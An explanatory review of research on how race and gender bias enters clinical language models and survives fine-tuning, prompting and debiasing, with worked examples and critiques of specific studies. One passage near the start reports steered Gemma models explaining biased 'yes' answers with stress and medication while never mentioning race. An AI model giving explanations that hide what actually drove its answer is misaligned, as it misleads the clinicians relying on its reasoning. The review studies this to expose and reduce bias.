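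About a third of the bias therefore remained even when the text contained no words for race. The researchers had assigned the condition at random, so medical differences between the groups could not explain this bias. The model in this simulation only counted words, and a model that inferred race more accurately could pass on more of the bias.

### Race inside a language model

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for such information inside two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Ahsan and Wallace used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates this list into about 16,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher can often work out what a feature represents by looking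 at the text that activates it most strongly.

They ran discharge summaries from MIMIC-III through both models and searched for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, but a single feature predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. This feature was active on "African American" and on conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, but also on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police.

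To find out whether the feature affects the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it artificially. If z is the feature's activation and z_max the highest activation of any feature on that text, they replaced z with

z + α · z_max,

where α sets the strength of the change. They then asked whether each of 500 hospital patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one, or 51 and 80 percentage points. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed it by only −0.01 and +0.09.

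This did not show in the models' explanations. The prompt required each answer to begin with the patient's race, and after the change the smaller model identified the patient as Black every time and the larger one 78% of the time. Yet neither model's reasoning ever mentioned race as a factor. In one example, the model justified its "yes" with the patient's stress, anxiety and medication, so a clinician reading the explanation would see only medical reasons.

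These increases don't show how strongly an ordinary note would affect the answer, because Ahsan and Wallace chose α partly for producing many "yes" answers, though they also checked that the text stayed fluent. The feature is also active on gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as race. Still, the experiment shows that the models represent race and violence partly through the same feature, which is a clear case of association bias.

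If one feature carries the association, a developer might be able to switch it off. This helped in a simple task, in which Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They compared the unchanged models with the same models given an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and with the feature switched off without that instruction.

| Condition and model | No change | Instruction | Feature switched off |
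|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2 billion weights | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off race-related features barely helped in more realistic tasks. The models were given a hospital summary or a pain case in two versions, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient, and answered a yes-or-no question about diagnosis or treatment. Ahsan and Wallace switched off every feature they could identify as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap between the two versions did not change in three of five tests and shrank slightly in the other two, for example by 0.05 from 0.51 (on the model's internal scale) for uterine fibroids. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It reduced the gap in four of the five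 tests but overcorrected in the fifth, which was about cocaine.

Their explanation is that in a realistic note, a model's information about race is mixed with its information about illness. If so, a developer could not remove one without damaging the other. An earlier experiment supports this. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, traced gender and race through the layers of OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. They recorded the model's internal numbers for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them at a single point while the model was reading a request to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.

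Inserting the numbers at layer 18, in the middle of the model, made every invented patient male once the numbers were at least doubled. The numbers for "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, had the same effect, and also turned "she" into "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries. Changes at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 both affected race, which had no single location as gender did. Changing several neighbouring layers together worked better than changing one, but was still less reliable for race than for gender.

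The inserted characteristics also affected a clinical judgment. Ahsan and colleagues asked the model whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. It answered "yes" an average of 8.25 percentage points more often when the inserted word was "Black" than when it was "white", though the gap varied widely with the wording of the question. Inserting "female" instead of "male" made a difference of 3.5 points. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the model may have learned a real difference in rates. But the summaries were identical apart from the inserted characteristic, and each already described the individual patient's condition.

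### Inherited from the text or amplified by the model

Real differences between groups were also exaggerated among the patients OLMo invented. About 64% of US patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, are women, but 98% of OLMo's were. About 21% of US adults with hepatitis B are Asian, compared with 74% of OLMo's patients with the disease. The model may have learned the exaggeration from its training text, for instance because textbooks describe typical patients, or it may have amplified a smaller difference in the text.

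Comparing the model with real patients can't separate the two, and other steps can add to the exaggeration. OLMo-7B-Instruct had further training after pretraining. Ahsan and colleagues also report using a temperature of 0.7, which favours words that are already probable. In a choice between two words, it would raise a 76% preference to 84%.

The model's associations have to be compared with those in its training text. Soetan (2026) attempted this in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* and concluded that most of the bias came from amplification. ClinicalBERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides of them, but its training favours conditional frequencies, as next-word prediction does. Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, inserted descriptions such as "black female", and measured how this changed the probability of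 words like "refused", "requested" and "agitated", relative to "white male". Soetan then counted how often each word appeared in the notes of patients from each racial group.

Of 32 findings that Soetan describes as significant, 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction from the word counts, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. "Refused", for example, appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan calls these reversals amplification and infers that the model, not the training data, produced them.

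Soetan's definition of "reflecting" the data is unusual. A model that doubled the strength of a real pattern in the notes would still meet it, because the direction would be the same.

A reversal can also be inherited. The model's prediction depends on the words in the sentence, including "black", while the counts cover everything in Black patients' notes. Most of those notes don't state a race, if the 4.3% that Ahsan and Wallace found in discharge summaries from the same database is any guide. The two measures can then point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 10,000 sentences about each group:

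| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that state race | 500, of which 5 contain "refused" (1%) | 500, of which 10 contain "refused" (2%) |
| Other sentences | 9,500, of which 570 contain "refused" (6%) | 9,500, of which 285 contain "refused" (3%) |
| All sentences | 575 contain "refused" (5.75%) | 295 contain "refused" (2.95%) |

"Refused" is almost twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes overall, but in sentences that state the patient's race, it is half as common for Black patients. A model that reproduced this text perfectly would therefore give "refused" a lower probability after "black" than after "white", and Soetan's method would count that as contradicting the data. Soetan acknowledges that the counts ignore context but still bases the conclusion on them.

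Text other than hospital notes also shaped ClinicalBERT. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) describes several versions with different starting models. The version Soetan audited started from BioBERT, according to its Hugging Face page, *ClinicalBERT*. BioBERT had learned from biomedical abstracts and articles, and according to the survey *Transformers in Healthcare* (2023), it had started from the weights of the general model BERT. An association absent from the hospital notes could therefore come from either of these earlier stages. Researchers use the term "bias transfer" for bias that carries over from one model to the next, and Soetan's comparison can't distinguish it from amplification.

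The word counts look unreliable. All the published rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 words, and all those for Hispanic patients are multiples of 4.17. This suggests that one occurrence of a word changed the rate by that much, which would mean the samples had only about 2,100 and 2,400 words, compared with about 880 million in ClinicalBERT's training notes. For the word "compliance", the paper gives a higher rate for Black patients than for white patients in one place and a lower rate in another, which would reverse the classification.

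The paper also lists only 17 statistically significant results, so the 32 probably include comparisons that were not significant. The mismatch remains when those are left out, since 13 of the 16 significant results that can be compared with the counts run in the opposite direction to them. ClinicalBERT's predictions seem to differ from the raw word counts, but we can't tell from this whether the model amplified anything.

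A better test would train a model from scratch on known text, then compare the probability it assigns to "refused" after "the Black patient" with how often the word appears there in the text. Maslenkova and colleagues' nine models come closest to this test. Different architectures showed opposite biases after training on the same text, so something other than the text must have contributed. The researchers did not count the conditional frequencies that would show how much.

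Soetan also argues that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough. That may well be right for ClinicalBERT, even without amplification, because a model trained on perfectly balanced hospital notes would still have started from weights trained on other text.

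## Why fine-tuning can leave earlier bias in place

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and changes them only as much as needed to reduce errors on the new examples. It can leave an association from pretraining unchanged if the new examples don't involve it, even if those examples are fair.

### A worked example

Take a very simple model that estimates a patient's chance of needing urgent care. It computes a score z from the note and converts it to a probability p:

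z = s + bg

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s sums up the medical content of the note, and g is 1 if the note mentions a certain patient group and 0 otherwise. The weight b sets how much that mention counts. Suppose pretraining left b at −0.5. A patient with s = 0 gets an estimate of 50% if the note doesn't mention the group. If it does, z falls to −0.5 and the estimate falls to 38%, although nothing medical has changed.

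A hospital now fine-tunes the model on notes with labels y, where 1 means urgent and 0 means not urgent. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For b, the gradient over all the examples is

Σ (p − y)g.

The term p − y is the model's error on one example. The factor g appears because b affects the score only when the note mentions the group. If no example mentions it, g is always 0, so the sum is 0 and b stays at −0.5 however long the training lasts. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would slowly move b toward 0. The model may still get much better at judging chest pain. Tests on the hospital's own notes won't reveal the problem, because those notes don't mention the group either.

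Balanced examples do correct the weight b. Suppose the hospital adds 100 notes that mention the group, all with s = 0, and half of these patients needed urgent care. The model's estimates are too low, so the gradient, which is the sum of the errors, is 100 × (0.378 − 0.5), or about −12. Each training step changes b by the gradient times the learning rate, in the opposite direction. At a learning rate of 0.01, and with everything else fixed, the first step raises b by 0.12. After five steps b is −0.12 and the estimate is 47%. At a learning rate of 0.001, b is still −0.44 after five steps and the estimate is 39%. If the labels are biased, training on them can leave b where it is or make it worse.

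The examples also have to include patients outside the group. Suppose g marks female patients and a women's hospital does the fine-tuning, so g is always 1. Suppose too that the score includes a constant a, which applies to everyone and starts at 0. Because a and b have the same gradient, training raises both equally until the estimates for women are right, at a = 0.25 and b = −0.25. A woman with s = 0 correctly gets 50%, but if a general hospital then uses the model, a man with the same symptoms gets 56%. Half of the original bias is still in b, and the women's hospital could not have detected it without male patients.

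*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of this argument. In a linear model, the gradient from one example is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y is the label and x is the vector of the example's inputs. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of the examples' input vectors, so training can't change the model's response to a pattern orthogonal to all of them. Such patterns always exist when the model has more inputs than there are fine-tuning examples.

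### What limits the change in a language model

A language model has no single weight like b, and its later layers process all words with the same weights. If "Black" never appears in the fine-tuning notes, training barely changes the numbers that first represent that word. But it does change the later layers, which can weaken or strengthen the old association by accident. A note can also contain proxies for race. The feature for Black patients that Ahsan and Wallace found was also active on high blood pressure in pregnancy, so a note that never mentions race can still have the same effect as one with a small g. The gradient in a real network is therefore rarely exactly zero, but it can be too small to correct much.

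The method of fine-tuning can also limit how much the model changes. Some developers train only the last layer and freeze the rest. That layer can give more or less weight to the features it receives, but it can't alter them. If one feature combines race with illness, the last layer can only increase or decrease the influence of both together.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the update to each weight matrix to r independent directions. With a small r, training will mostly use these directions for the changes that reduce the loss most, and may leave out a correction that affects few patients. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, found signs of this when they trained Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B to replace toxic sentence endings about gender and sexuality with harmless ones. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic endings, while models with low ranks kept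 most of them. The model's word probabilities moved further from their original values as the rank increased. However, Das and colleagues report a single learning rate for these runs, and LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning, so the low-rank models may have kept the toxic endings because they had too little training.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across genders, races and religions, in two language models and two image models. LoRA made bias worse in some cases, but in many it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. So a hospital can't conclude that earlier bias has survived just because a model was fine-tuned with LoRA.

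Short training and a small learning rate limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, as the worked example showed. Developers often choose them because large changes can destroy abilities the model gained in pretraining.

### The dispute over bias transfer

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into models fine-tuned from it and cause harm there. If the hypothesis is right, correcting one pretrained model could prevent this harm in every model built on it.

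The tests used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to identify a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The data included more than 400,000 biographies, and bias was measured by how often the model was right about "she" biographies compared with "he" biographies. In the second task, the model had to pick out the toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. For this task, bias meant wrongly flagging harmless comments that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

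Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues added random noise to the pretrained model, subtracted gender associations from its word representations, or replaced all its weights with random ones. These changes barely affected the bias after fine-tuning in the occupation task. Even a model with no pretraining had occupational biases that correlated at 0.93 with those of the normal model. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no such relationship.) For the toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64. The fine-tuned model still recognised "he" surgeons 1.3 times as often as "she" surgeons, however strongly the researchers corrected for gender associations.

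A regression then compared the two possible sources of bias. In the occupation task, a 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct answers for "she" to those for "he". A large reduction in the pretrained model's pronoun bias went with a rise of only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, 10% more toxic mentions of an identity term went with 6.3% more false alarms, while a large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations went with 3.7% more. Fine-tuning data explained most of the bias, although pretraining clearly mattered in the toxicity task.

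But simple changes to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias. Giving each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies barely changed the pattern (a correlation of 0.94). In the toxicity task, the researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term (the g = 0 case in the worked example). The pretrained model's biases hardly changed (0.93), while those of a model without pretraining bore almost no resemblance to the original (0.09). The pretrained model even classified the single word "gay" as toxic, because it had learned the association in pretraining and the fine-tuning data had no comments containing the word that could correct it.

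Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment on BERT with similar results. They then cleaned the biographies more thoroughly by deleting the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's own representations. Bias fell for every occupation. If they also deleted these words from the test biographies, bias may have fallen only because the model had fewer clues to gender, while the old association remained in its weights.

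Some earlier evidence favoured the hypothesis. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a two-stage method that first trains a model to be less biased on one task, then fine-tunes it on another without further correction. The reduction in bias carried over to the second task. Steed and colleagues altered the word representations directly instead of training the model to avoid biased answers, which may be why their corrections did not last.

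### Image models and the role of missing examples

Salman and colleagues, however, found that bias in image models can survive fine-tuning. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard training collection, and trained models on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned the models on other images without squares. When they added the square back during testing, it caused mistakes across a range of new tasks. The effect was stronger when they fine-tuned only the last layer, but it also occurred when they fine-tuned the whole network.

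Next they put the square on random images in the fine-tuning data, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when all layers could change, but some of it remained when only the last layer could.

More natural biases also persisted. In one test, the pretraining images showed people with dogs but not with cats. The model was then fine-tuned on images of dogs and cats without people, but the presence of a person still affected its answers. In another test, the model had learned from faces in which the men were mostly old and the women mostly young. It still tended to classify men as old after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, with no men. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias when only the last layer was trainable.

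In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned all layers and found that the right data could largely undo biases from pretraining. They pretrained one model to tell men from women and three others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 face images to recognise attributes such as earrings or bags under the eyes. The gendered model ended up more biased than the others on four of the 11 attributes. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning images, or harder to recognise than gender itself. More fine-tuning data also reduced the inherited bias. The choice of pretrained model stopped mattering after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

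Wang and Russakovsky then changed the mix of images. In the original data for one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The table shows the results of raising that share, using 1,024 images each time. The gap is the false-alarm rate for women minus the rate for men, so a negative number means the model wrongly reported eye bags more often in men.

| Women among people with eye bags | Gap in false-alarm rates | Accuracy (AUC) |
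|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Collecting new images is expensive, but giving more weight to existing ones achieved part of the same effect. At an effective share of 40%, the gap was −0.17.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion. That explains only part of the difference, because Salman and colleagues also saw bias survive when they trained every layer. In those cases, the fine-tuning data lacked the relevant feature (squares, people, or men), whereas Wang and Russakovsky's images always included both men and women. Salman and colleagues could also overwrite the bias when they trained all layers on images in which the square appeared at random. Freezing doesn't always preserve bias, either. Wang and Russakovsky cite an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining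 only the last layer helped overcome a false correlation, though it used about 130,000 images.

These results are old. RoBERTa and the image models are tiny by current standards, and they sort inputs into fixed categories instead of generating text. A clinical language model today is more likely to be a large generative model that a hospital adapts with a prompt.

### The same pattern before and after prompting

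*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. Earlier studies had often used different measures of bias before and after adaptation, so a weak link between bias at the two stages could have come from the measures themselves. *Bias after Prompting* used the same measure at both stages.

Each of their 3,160 test sentences contained two occupations and a pronoun, as in this invented example: "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was running late." For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model linked it to a male pronoun than to a female one. They averaged the absolute differences to get an overall bias score in percentage points, where 0 is ideal. Before prompting the model, they compared the probabilities it gave the two occupations. Then they asked it a multiple-choice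 question, either with no worked examples or with three.

For all four models, the biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. Occupations that a model had linked to men stayed linked to men, and the most strongly linked ones mostly stayed at the top. With prompts to reason step by step, the correlation was at least 0.97. In a separate test with questions about other characteristics, it was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance and 0.69 for religion. The minimum was only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

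A correlation measures whether the pattern survives, not how large the bias is. If a model's biases for three occupations fell from 60, −40 and −10 to 30, −20 and −5, the correlation would be exactly 1, although every bias had halved. Llama 3 70B came close to this, as the average scores show:

| Model | Before prompting | Question alone | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 27.79 | 25.72 |
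| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 11.18 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 27.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | unclear | 29.15 |

(The paper gives Mistral exactly the same results as Llama 3 8B for the question alone, in all eight columns of its table. This looks like a copying error.)

Most of the remaining bias was in sentences whose grammar allowed either answer. When given only the question, Llama 3 70B scored 17.09 on these sentences and 2.67 on sentences with only one correct answer. If clinical cases work similarly, earlier associations will affect the model's answers most when the note supports more than one answer.

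Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it isn't very surprising that the pattern of bias survives it. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning reduced average bias a little, from 40.87 to 34.06 for Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 for Falcon. It left the pattern of bias almost intact, with a correlation between the patterns before and after tuning of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

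The researchers also tried to change this pattern with prompts. Instructions to avoid bias lowered Llama 3 8B's average score only from 27.79 to 25.83, and two methods that had the model review its own answer raised it slightly. Temporarily replacing gendered terms with neutral ones cut the score to 5.67 and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 for Mistral and Falcon. Telling Llama 3 8B that most people in an occupation were of the less expected gender produced a negative correlation (−0.47), meaning that many of its biases had reversed.

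Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the earlier bias caused the later one. Instruction data can contain the same stereotypes as web text, so a model could learn them from both.

### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning data

Swapping the fine-tuning data between models can help to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, errors of judgment such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". If the instruction data were the main source of these biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases.

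Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a score from −1 to 1 that is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is still low, so much of the variation remained unexplained. The experiment used LoRA, which might have favoured the original model, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

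The most detailed evidence comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), which examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in their training. It compared the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through instruction tuning, preference training and a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

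Yahia and colleagues also tested whether later training had changed the way three small models represent these stereotypes. They scrambled the word for the group, which weakened the model's preference, then restored the model's activations at one point and measured how much of the preference came back. Activations from the model before the later training stages restored the preference in the finished model about as well as the finished model's own. The strength of the preference did change somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

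This is good evidence that the usual later stages leave the underlying associations in place, at least in small models. But sentence probabilities may not match a chatbot's answers, because preference training can teach a model to avoid offensive replies without removing the association. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested larger models and found that weight changes that reduced bias in the original Llama and Mistral models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions, so the two versions probably store the bias in much the same way. The paper's conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify such bias is too strong, since instruction tuning is rarely designed to correct a particular association.

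Later training can even overcorrect a model's average output while leaving its earlier stereotypes in place. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. After the three later stages of training, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the original model. If the original had made half of the workers women, the later versions would have made 70%, 73% and 76% of them women. Yet the differences between stereotypically male and female occupations persisted, which a check of only the overall share of women would have missed. Part of the first increase may come from a change in the prompt, because the original model could not follow instructions and had to continue a first-person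 text instead.

### When earlier bias is likely to survive

The experiments used different models and measures, but together they suggest that bias from pretraining is most likely to survive when:

- the fine-tuning examples rarely mention the group, or include nobody outside it
- the examples are few, or training is too short or too cautious to move the weights far
- the group and the outcome are correlated in the new examples, so the old association still helps to predict the labels
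- the correct answer is harder to work out from the case than the patient's group is
- the developer adapts the model only with a prompt, or trains only its last layer.

Earlier bias is least likely to survive fine-tuning when a developer trains all layers on many examples with sound labels, in which patient group and outcome vary independently. Hospital notes seldom provide such examples. Most discharge summaries in the Boston database don't state the patient's race, so a model fine-tuned on notes like these would get few direct corrections to what it had already learned about race.

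## What fine-tuning has done to bias in medical models

Fine-tuning can correct an old association if the new examples contradict it often enough. Medical researchers have tried to supply such examples, and some have penalised bias directly during training. Most of their experiments reduced at least one kind of bias, but several left other kinds in place, and one seems to have reversed a gap instead of closing it.

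### Removing gender from a model of hospital notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining SciBERT on notes from MIMIC-III. Before this training, SciBERT's completions already differed by the patient's race. When the researchers had it complete a note about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", it filled in "hospital" as the destination for the white patient and "prison" for the Black patient.

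Training on the hospital notes added gender associations to the model. Zhang and colleagues wrote sentences on eight topics, such as diabetes and HIV, and compared the probabilities the models gave to male and female words. The difference was significant for two topics in SciBERT and for seven in the new model. High blood pressure is about equally common in men and women, but it appeared more often in this hospital's notes for men, and the new model gave male words a higher probability in sentences about it.

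The researchers then used the new model for 57 tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die in hospital or had kidney failure. They froze its weights and trained only a small classifier on its output. The table shows how often recall (the share of true cases the classifier found) differed significantly between one group and the rest.

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap (of 57) | Share of these gaps in the group's favour |
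|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 62% |
| Black patients | 5 | 20% |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0% |
| Patients on Medicare | 33 | 85% |
| Patients on Medicaid | 20 | 20% |

With 57 tasks, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps, so the result for Black patients is weak evidence by itself. There are far too many insurance gaps for chance to explain, but they may not all be bias. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, and the classifier also gave Medicare patients more false alarms in 45 tasks. If these patients had more of the illnesses, the classifier would generally give them higher scores, which would produce both results.

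Zhang and colleagues tried to remove gender from the model by repeating the pretraining with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the patient's gender from the model's internal numbers. Training adjusted the model so that the adversary would fail, a method called adversarial debiasing. This reduced the number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in false alarms stayed at 20.

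The adversary failed to predict the patient's group during training, but a new classifier could still extract information about it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversary was too small to find everything the model had stored. They also doubt that removing this information was the right goal. A model with no information about gender would tend to flag equal shares of men and women, which is wrong for any disease more common in one of them.

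More encouragingly, *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP* (also 2020) reports that correcting the numerical representations of clinical words could give a good balance between fairness and accuracy.

### Balanced cases and a reversed gap

A developer can keep the patient's group in the training cases and show the model that it doesn't change the right answer. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, used difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, each with four possible answers. They wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of each case and added one of five ethnicities or none. They left out cases about pregnancy and women's health, so the right answer was meant to be the same in every version. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples, balanced across genders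 and ethnicities.

The table shows how many percentage points the model's accuracy was above or below its accuracy on the versions that gave no gender (first two rows) or no ethnicity (the rest).

| Patient described as | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.49 | −2.49 |
| Male | +0.93 | −3.49 |
| Arab | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian | −3.47 | +2.51 |
| Black | +2.48 | −2.44 |
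| Hispanic | −1.49 | +2.51 |
| White | −3.47 | +1.52 |

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mitigated the gender bias. Their main evidence is SkewSize, a measure of how lopsided a patient characteristic's effect is across the possible answers, where 0 is ideal. The SkewSize for gender went from −0.25 to −0.02. The accuracy gap between women and men shrank less, from 1.56 points to 1.00, and the model became less accurate for both women and men than for patients whose gender was not stated.

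For ethnicity, SkewSize went from −0.49 to 0.60, reversing direction and ending slightly further from 0. Answers for Black patients went from the most accurate of any group to the least accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups grew from 5.95 points to 7.92.

These changes may be partly due to chance. The results table has no error margins, and most of its figures are close to multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit about 200 test cases per group. If so, the whole reversal for Black patients comes from about ten answers. It is also unclear why training on balanced examples would create a new gap. Training lasted only two passes through the data. Benkirane and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could not examine the model's weights for a cause.

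Researchers fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4o mini to write explanations, then measured how closely the wording resembled sentences about women or about men. For female patients, the average score fell from 3.02 to 0.13, where 0 is neutral. But in cardiology cases, the wording was already masculine (−1.24) and became more so (−1.94). The score doesn't show whether the explanations were medically worse for women, and no clinicians reviewed them.

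Prompts had no consistent effect. Benkirane and colleagues added an instruction to avoid bias, either alone or with a request to reason step by step. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and prompt | Male | Female | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, instruction | −3.83 | −3.90 | −2.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instruction and reasoning | +1.74 | −0.53 | +0.85 |
| Llama 3, instruction | −0.50 | −2.14 | −0.15 |
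| Llama 3, instruction and reasoning | −0.37 | −2.14 | −1.28 |

The instruction alone made GPT-4 Turbo less accurate for men and women by almost the same amount, so it didn't narrow the gender gap. But it moved the model's SkewSize for ethnicity closer to 0, from −0.68 to 0.06. With the longer prompt, Llama 3's SkewSize for gender moved further from 0, from −0.20 to −0.39. These models are now old, and a hospital could not assume that a prompt that helped one of them would help its own model.

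### Steadier triage answers

The clearest success is the children's hospital's fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared that model with nine other open models. They ran each model on 352 cases from the hospital, first with the medical details alone and then with one of 39 short phrases added, such as "Uninsured" or "Requires interpreter at triage". The prompt told the models to ignore such information.

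Across all the phrases, the original Qwen2.5-7B changed its triage level 16.02% of the time, and the fine-tuned version did so 5.27% of the time. The next table covers only the phrases least likely to have a medical meaning. It leaves out one small model whose triage levels varied too much between identical runs to test, and another general model, GPT-OSS-20B.

| Model | Level changed by race or language | Level changed by money, area or housing |
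|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 22.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8% | 56.8% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B (medical) | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT (medical) | 12.6% | 20.3% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT (medical) | 40.5% | 41.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT (medical) | 71.7% | 70.7% |

Neither size nor medical training reliably made a model steadier. GPT-OSS-120B has about 17 times as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B but changed its answer about three times as often. The medical models ranged from steadier than the original Qwen2.5-7B to far less steady.

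A model could also get a low score by ignoring everything added to a case. To rule this out, Aljohani and colleagues added symptoms that should make a case more urgent. When the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 85.8% of cases for the original model. When the child was in severe pain, the figures were 89.8% and 63.9%. Fine-tuning therefore made the model more responsive to medical facts and less responsive to the other phrases. Race or language also changed the fine-tuned model's urgency level only 3.5% of the time on 245 practice cases written in the style of the official triage handbook. However, the fine-tuning data included 245 handbook-style cases too, so this may not be a fully independent check.

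Most of the remaining changes don't look like racial bias. The fine-tuned model changed its urgency level in 4.8% of cases when the child was described as white and in 4.3% when the child was described as Black. The original model showed clearer differences between groups. It gave a less urgent level in 18.2% of cases when the family was described as having stable housing, and a more urgent one in 15.6% when the family was described as homeless or at risk of homelessness. After fine-tuning, these shares fell to 3.4% and 2.8%.

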